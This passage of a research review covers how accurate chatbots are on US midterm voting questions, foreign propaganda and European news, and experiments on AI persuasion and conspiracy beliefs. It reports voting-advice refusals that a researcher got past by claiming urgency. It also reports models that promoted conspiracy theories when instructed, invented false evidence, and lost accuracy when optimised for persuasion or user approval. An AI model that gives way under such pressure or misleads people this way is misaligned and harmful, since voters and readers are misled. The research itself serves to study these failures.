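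0.52 × 0.22 ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percent. If a missing district also counts as a failure, the figure is 59 percent. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported "a nearly 48-percent error rate", which counts only the guides that named no district and leaves out the ones that named the wrong district. A guide without a district is incomplete, since every voter has a House race, but it doesn't direct anyone to the wrong candidates.

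### False stories from Russia, China and Iran

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested how chatbots handle foreign propaganda. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, a neutral one such as "Did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard typed all 30 questions into the six chatbots most used in the United States, all of which could search the web: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

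NPR then judged the opening, analysis and conclusion of each of the 180 answers. It classed an answer as a debunk if all three parts were right, a complete failure if none were, and "muddled" otherwise, as with Meta AI's answer with the buried caveat.

On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. For example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was wrong.

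This is a better result than those of NewsGuard's regular monitor, but the monitor also includes prompts that deliberately try to defeat the safeguards, and the NPR test had none. The sample is also too small to rank the chatbots finely. With *n* questions and a debunk rate of *p*, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a chatbot that debunks the claims in 75 percent of 30 questions, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because the questions come in pairs about the same story.

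NPR also ran the 30 queries through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. To make the comparison fair, NPR counted only complete failures against the chatbots. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. Both standards were lenient, because a muddled answer didn't count against a chatbot and a search page could pass with a single good link, even if the user had to pick it out from several bad ones.

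The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the chatbots. Overall, they debunked most of the stories but failed completely more often than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries debunked the story most of the time, Bing's mostly failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. These rates cover different sets of queries, because Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 queries and Bing for fewer than half.

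Google defended the "failed" responses as useful and objected that such queries are rare and don't represent normal use. That is a good reason not to treat the results as the failure rate for ordinary searches. It matters less for NPR's purpose, which was to find out what happens when someone who has heard one of these stories looks it up. Google also said it had already updated some of the responses. Microsoft's search engine no longer produces a summary for the failed queries NPR sent it.

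NPR also noticed that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in the answers that failed than in those that succeeded. These sites may have misled it, or the failed answers may have been about stories that few reliable pages covered. Wack found in a working paper that AI tools are less accurate where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

### The American midterms

De la Fuente and colleagues ran their audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. They wrote 20 prompts for each of ten states. Fifteen were ordinary voter questions, and five were built around a false or misleading claim. Six models answered each prompt once in English and once in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 responses.

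Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 71 percent were accurate and complete, 16 percent were incomplete or unclear, and 12 percent were outdated or inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania officials can't reject a mail ballot just because the voter misdated the envelope. Every model missed this ruling in at least one of the two languages.

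GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete English answers 89 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent, while the other four models scored between 61 and 66 percent. With 150 answers per model, the gap between the top two could be due to chance, but their lead over the other four could not.

The report counts only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12 percent of the total, as able to affect someone's ability to vote. That figure is probably too low, because the report's coding guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip to the polls. Some, but not all, of the omissions were minor, so the true figure lies between 12 and 29 percent. However, the researchers chose states with recent changes in the law or a history of disputes, where models are most likely to make mistakes.

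The models handled false claims much better than ordinary questions. They refuted the claims 91 percent of the time in English and 89 percent in Spanish, and affirmed them in only 4 of 300 English responses and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Another model classified the responses, and people checked a 5 percent sample. Most of the claims were old controversies that journalists had already investigated. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting in North Carolina, a vaguer subject. Most of the errors in this audit involved dates, exceptions and documents that had changed or that the models left out, so a content rule against repeating election myths would have prevented few of them.

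Spanish speakers got worse answers to the ordinary questions, mainly because the models left out more information. Only 55 percent of those answers were accurate and complete. Innovating for the Public Good found that in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32 percent of the responses to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

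For that much larger study, the consultancy Dewey Digital had collected 151,872 answers from seven products by late October, covering 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics stated something outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all the questions, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1 percent of the answers contained a clear factual error.

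The rates of outdated or inaccurate answers were similar in the two tests, at 12 and 13.9 percent, although the tests used different questions and products and took place in different months. But de la Fuente and colleagues count all such answers in their test as potentially harmful, while Innovating for the Public Good counts fewer than half of those in its test.

Error rates also varied widely between products in this study. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. Anthropic replied that part of the research had used the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The researchers said they had compared Claude's replies through the interface with those on its website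 and found them similar.

In the *Post*'s review, Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, mainly because they usually named no district. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which has none this year. Claude listed candidates for Wyoming's state treasurer and school superintendent as opponents in the US Senate race. In Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT copied a wrong district from a site it cited, which labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner has since fixed the mistake.

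In response, OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information. Google said that its systems automatically check AI Mode's claims about elections against trusted data. But AI Mode had assigned an address in Maryland's 4th district to the 5th and told the voter that Steny Hoyer, who is retiring, was running there. The check can therefore miss errors, though this example doesn't show how many it catches. Microsoft said it was looking into the results, and Amazon stopped Alexa from making voter guides.

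States United, a nonprofit that works on election security, reported the lowest error rate. It tested ChatGPT and Google's AI results in autumn 2025 and in January and February 2026. The share of responses with a verifiable error fell from 8.2 percent for ChatGPT and 6.9 percent for Google to zero for both. The first round covered six states and the second mainly three, so the actual improvement may be smaller. Many accurate answers were incomplete. ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about races for governor.

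| Study | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | A clear factual error, all questions | 5.1% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | An answer on voting logistics that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | A wrong district, share of all guides | about 11% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Outdated or inaccurate, English | 12% |
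| Innovating for the Public Good | Outdated or inaccurate, voting logistics | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | A wrong district, share of guides that named one | 22% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, English | 29% |
| Forum AI, from Bloomberg | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, from Bloomberg | A fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

The number of voters who received a wrong answer depends on how many people ask as well as on these error rates. Estimates of how many ask vary as much as the error rates do. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, while Wilkins cites a Pew survey from late October that put the share of voters who had done so at 8 percent.

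### Civic questions and news in Britain and Europe

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, built its audit around repetition. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The scoring used five criteria:

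- factuality: the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly
- transparency: the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty
- timeliness: the information is current
- consistency: the answer stays materially the same over time and across wordings
- civic responsibility: the answer is balanced and doesn't amplify misinformation

Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. The typical faults were like those in the American studies. Chatbots presented old policies or figures as current and gave one UK nation's rules as if they applied across the UK. A few chatbots were also inconsistent, including one that "abandoned a coherent answer altogether".

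Full Fact (2026) got less reassuring results with newer material. In August 2026, it asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, on subjects including wars and the royal family. Several gave false answers, both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims. The benchmark's questions concern long-standing subjects with plenty of official pages, whereas there may be almost none about a fake from last week. The errors after publication are more worrying, because the evidence was online by then and the chatbots either didn't find it or didn't use it.

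The broadest test of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem, not necessarily a factual error, in 45 percent of the answers. The most common problem was missing, misleading or incorrect sourcing, which affected 31 percent of answers, while 20 percent had major problems with accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The answers date from mid-2025, and all four companies have changed their products since.

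### Whether an audit can test a rule or a check

These audits compare finished products that differ in their models, system prompts, search tools and guardrails, so it is hard to attribute the results to any one control. In de la Fuente and colleagues' audit, government sites made up 95 percent of GPT-5.5's citations on ordinary questions and 38 percent of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models. This doesn't show that restricting a model to official sources is useless, because nobody tested whether Gemini would have been more accurate with GPT-5.5's sources.

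Comparing answers from the same set of models in that audit suggests that retrieval matters a good deal. Answers that cited nothing, probably because the model hadn't searched, were complete only about a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. But the models chose when to search, so the questions they answered from memory may have differed from the rest.

An audit can reach a firmer conclusion when it tests whether a rule holds at all, because a few clear breaches are enough to show that it doesn't. In a test that McQue reported for NPR and Bot Mutiny summarises, NPR posed as three New York voters: a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five chatbots at first declined to say whom to vote for. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying that the voter was in a hurry, and within two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had given the liberal and the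 conservative a list of candidates. Grok first said "I can't and won't tell you whom to vote for", then gave a "simple, quick list". Innovating for the Public Good calls refusals that give way like this "leaky refusals".

OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude's lists were based only on the criteria in the prompts, and that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01 percent of US conversations in one week in September. Both replies concern how often this happens and don't change the finding that an impatient voter can get most of these chatbots to answer after they first refuse. Such refusals offer little protection against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

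Researchers can also compare a product before and after a change. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that Gemini often declined to answer election questions before the British election of July 2024. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Gemini was starting to answer more of them. But Google had replaced the underlying model several times in between, so a difference in accuracy couldn't be attributed to the looser rule alone.

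States United's second round happened to include a much tighter comparison, because Google began replacing its written summaries on election questions with lists of links around 2 February 2026, partway through the round. The summaries had averaged about 225 words and mentioned a state election website 55.6 percent of the time. The lists never recommended one in words, although the number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6 per response. The summaries in that round contained no verifiable errors, so replacing them removed none, and users lost the explanation of which link to trust.

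Even this comparison is imperfect, because Google went back to summaries on some days and the researchers can't be sure that nothing else changed. They had also set up an account with a history of reading sceptical material about elections, to see whether it would get different answers. The switch prevented that test, because all 79 of the account's responses came after it and consisted only of links. When the researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, its answer included both accuracy and making search more profitable. This is weak evidence of Google's reasons, because a model has no special access to its maker's decisions.

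The comparison of Claude's website with its developer interface comes close to testing the same model with and without the app's safeguards. If the answers really were similar, the safeguards did little for accuracy on those questions. However, this was an internal check, and the account of it gives no figures.

Researchers can more easily change one control and hold the rest fixed outside a live product. Mushkani changed only the system prompt, Huang and colleagues only the constitution, and Waight and colleagues only the extra training documents. Each could attribute a difference to that change, but none measured how often a model gives false answers to the questions people ask chatbots.

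OpenAI and Amazon both appeared to change how their chatbots handled voter guides after the *Post* contacted them. If companies fix only the answers that failed an audit, repeating the same questions won't show whether the chatbot has improved more generally. A second test should therefore include new questions on the same subjects. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) call for such monitoring to be continuous.

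To measure a single control, researchers would put the same questions to the same version of a model on the same days, with the control on for half of the runs and off for the other half. They would need a lot of answers. Suppose 14 percent of answers about voting are wrong without a check and 10 percent with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, they would need about

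7.84 × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.90)/0.04² ≈ 1,030

answers in each half, or more if many of them concern the same few rules. Outsiders can already do this for web search or a system prompt of their own through a developer interface. For a company's own guardrails and its hidden prompt, only the company can turn the control off.

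## What accurate and inaccurate answers do to readers' beliefs

Audits count a chatbot's false answers, but readers also affect how many people end up believing something false. Some dismiss a correct answer, and others catch an error in the chatbot's answer by checking the official page.

### How answers can improve while beliefs get worse

A more accurate chatbot can leave more people with false beliefs if its users check its answers less often. Suppose 100 Minnesotans ask a chatbot whether they can still register to vote, and it gives 20 of them a wrong answer. If 60 percent of users check with the election office, 12 of the 20 discover the mistake and 8 believe the wrong answer. The operator then improves the chatbot so that only 10 answers are wrong, but users now trust it so much that only 10 percent check. One of the 10 discovers the mistake and 9 believe the wrong answer, one more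 than before.

In this simple model, the share of users with a false belief is

*e* × (1 − *c*),

where *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *c* is the share of users who check. The model assumes that checking always reveals a mistake and that everyone who doesn't check believes the answer. Beliefs can also improve while the answers stay the same, for instance if a more prominent link leads more people to check.

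To measure belief directly, researchers usually ask people how confident they are in a claim before and after they use a chatbot.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised each belief in a sentence, and the participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned 2,190 believers to a conversation in which the model either tried to talk them out of the theory, responding to the reasons they had given, or discussed a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs. Each conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

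In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. About 27 percent of those who discussed it ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The researchers found no significant rebound when they contacted participants again after ten days and two months. In the second experiment, belief fell 12.3 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group.

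A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the model's claims from a sample of conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. The model did not reduce their belief on average, though there were too few of them for a reliable estimate.

*Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern in June 2026. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the article didn't match those in the published analysis, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers report that their corrected results agree with the originals in direction, statistical significance and size, but the journal was still evaluating them. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI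 chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

The original team has since tested why the conversations work. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 2,193 new participants and changed one feature at a time. These are the results with GPT-4:

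| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 10.9 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed reliably from the original. The experiment couldn't detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so the other features may still have small effects. The last version removed several things at once, including specific facts, sources and counterarguments, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

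With the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 in a control group. A single message from the model had about 79 percent of the effect of a whole conversation. This result is more relevant to everyday use, since many people ask a chatbot only one question. But the message responded to reasons the participant had written down, which people seldom include in an ordinary question.

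People don't seem to change their minds merely because they defer to a machine. *Just the Facts* found that conversations with AI had a large effect even among people with little trust in it, and *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports that the method also works when participants think they are talking to a person. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the method to one of the oldest families of conspiracy theories.

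The effects are large compared with those in other research on conspiracy beliefs, but most participants remained believers. Average confidence after the conversation with GPT-5.2 was still 66 out of 100. The participants were paid volunteers in online studies, whereas a committed believer at home may never start such a conversation, or may leave when the chatbot disagrees.

A chatbot has less evidence to offer in the first days after an event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in conspiracy theories about these events fell by about 7 points more among people who talked with a chatbot than in a control group, roughly half the effect for older theories.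 The conversations reduced belief more than a fixed list of the known facts did.

Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts and more on arguing for caution while information was missing. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, participants who had discussed the first attempt with the model were less likely to believe that the truth would stay hidden. The Kirk experiment had no such effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan, though participants' general belief in conspiracy theories was about 3 points lower.

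### Talking people into them

The same ability can mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects, and it promoted the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it was instructed to.

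The researchers then told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still reduced belief by about 11 points when arguing against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for one, down from 11.9. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it should have promoted a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory once it began to present facts.

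The remaining 4.6 points show that mostly accurate output can still make readers' beliefs less accurate. Under this instruction, fewer than 6 percent of the model's claims in favour of the theories were clearly false, so an automated check would have passed most of them. Yet people came away more convinced of theories that were nearly all false. The model had selected true but suggestive facts and left out the context.

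A further experiment used four newer models with their normal safeguards and gave them explicit permission to invent evidence:

| Model told to promote a theory | Change in belief (points) | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

Claude's rate of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini, but Claude raised belief in the theory at least as much. A developer who ranked these three models by factual accuracy would have learned little about which one misled people most. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so a capable model can resist this kind of misuse.

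Participants were more careful about what they would post. The proportion willing to post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after a model argued against it. When a model argued for the theory, the proportion rose by less than 9 points, whichever model participants had talked to. The posts were hypothetical, but the results suggest that some people who come to believe a claim still hesitate to repeat it.

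### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest study of this question, with 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. After talking with a model trying to persuade them, participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with a control group's. They also used a model with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and on a sample of claims its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

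The most effective instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective, and tailoring arguments to the person added less than a point.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to give plenty of facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

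The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent of these were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate. A user of the most persuasive combinations would therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

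The falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Asking for many facts may cause the inaccuracy, because a model that runs out of good evidence has to use something else. This fits the conspiracy experiments, in which accurate arguments were highly effective.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on policy, which aren't true or false in the way a claim about a voting deadline is. They found that people read more false claims, but didn't test whether people believed each one. The changes in opinion also faded more than the changes in conspiracy beliefs did, with 36 to 42 percent of the effect remaining after a month.

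### What this implies for a model trained to please its users

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a method that resembles ordinary training on human preferences. They trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, then had the chatbot write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest score. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The score did not take accuracy into account, so a less accurate reply could be sent if it was predicted to be more persuasive.

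A developer who wants satisfied users would instead train the reward model to predict their ratings, but those ratings can also favour falsehood. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people rated the arguments of the model promoting conspiracy theories 4.11 out of 5 on average, and those of the model debunking them 3.84. They also thought the promoting model gave them more new information and was more cooperative, and they considered the two models about equally unbiased. Training on these ratings would tend to reward the model that misled people.

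Part of the gap probably reflects sycophancy, because the participants had chosen theories they found partly credible and the debunking model had to disagree with them. Neither study trained a chatbot to maximise satisfaction, so the size of the effect in a real product is unknown. Developers can also reward accuracy separately. The experiment with truthful arguments gives some reason for optimism, because telling the model to use them greatly reduced its ability to mislead people and hardly affected its ability to correct them.

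### How readers respond to fact-checks

A conspiracy experiment mostly tests whether people give up a false belief. A good fact-checker should also help them believe what is true. Researchers therefore measure discernment,

*D* = *T* − *F*,

where *T* is the share of true headlines that people believe and *F* is the share of false ones. Someone who believes 60 percent of true headlines and 30 percent of false ones has a discernment of 30 points. A warning that made this person doubt everything equally could lower the figures to 50 and 20 percent, leaving discernment unchanged.

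In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also read a fact-check of each headline by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Yet discernment among these readers was 4.5 points lower than in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 points.

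ChatGPT's answers on the true headlines help explain the gap. It confirmed only three, labeled four false and gave uncertain answers on 13. The human fact-checks worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT could seldom do. When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points.

Newer models do better at correcting readers' beliefs. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans discuss political headlines with GPT-5.1 chatbots that could search the web. Some chatbots had left-leaning sources and instructions, and others had right-leaning ones. Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the user's. But people also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong or inconclusive.

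The stronger model can't take all the credit for the improvement. Participants in the newer study had to talk with the chatbot and then rated the same headline again, whereas DeVerna and colleagues compared separate groups who read fixed text. Both studies nevertheless found that people followed some wrong verdicts. That matters on a platform such as X, where users made about 1.56 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, according to a count cited in *Fact-check?*

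Accurate fact-checks may also have the least influence on the people who most need them. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), Americans used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims. People who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to find the exchanges more credible, as did younger people and those familiar with ChatGPT.

Help from a chatbot may not teach people to judge claims on their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), participants were 21 percentage points more accurate when they had AI help. But by the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items just after using the AI had fallen by 15.3 points, mainly because they missed fake content. Their accuracy before each session did not change significantly, so the decline may be a temporary loss of vigilance more than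 a lasting loss of skill.

### Citations, stated uncertainty and warnings

Citations let readers check an answer, but few do. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems* (2026) recorded how often users hovered over a source or clicked on it. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Users were mostly satisfied, even with chatbots whose references were less accurate. The 12 percent click rate is close to the 10 percent of users who check in the second half of the Minnesota example, where most wrong answers go unnoticed.

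Simply including a citation can also raise readers' trust. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their own responses and seemed to make the AI's answers more credible. People who checked the sources became better at telling when to rely on the AI, though some still relied on it too much. Citations may therefore give false reassurance to readers who don't open them.

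The form of the evidence also affects how well readers judge an answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to judge AI answers, some of which contained known errors. People worked faster with a few relevant passages than with the full document, and were about as accurate. They were also fast with an AI-written explanation of whether the source supported the answer, but they trusted it too much and made more mistakes. For a question about a registration deadline, an operator would do better to show the source sentence that gives the date than a second model's assessment that the answer is correct.

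Even readers who become more sceptical may not act differently. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that matches each claim in an answer about academic papers with its evidence. People trusted the AI less after using the tool, but relied on its answers as much as before. The study links this to limits on their time and attention.

Readers can become more likely to believe a false claim when a model expresses uncertainty about it. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT was unsure about them, though this result comes from only two headlines. Its replies often described the event as possible but included no information about it, which readers could take as partial support. After the Trump shooting, a model that stressed how little was known reduced belief in a plot, but it also explained that missing information isn't evidence of one.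 No one has compared the two kinds of wording directly, but the contrast suggests that a model should explain what its uncertainty means for the claim.

The evidence is weakest for general disclaimers. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) argues that small print urging users to verify answers covers up the problem of errors, and that designers should help people recognise when a system is wrong. None of these experiments compared the same answers with and without a general disclaimer like the one New York added to MyCity, so the effect of such disclaimers on belief is unknown.

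The closest test is a version of the conspiracy experiment in which participants knew beforehand that the model would try to change their minds. Knowing this had no detectable effect on how much their beliefs changed. A specific correction had a much larger effect. After GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and another model rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level.
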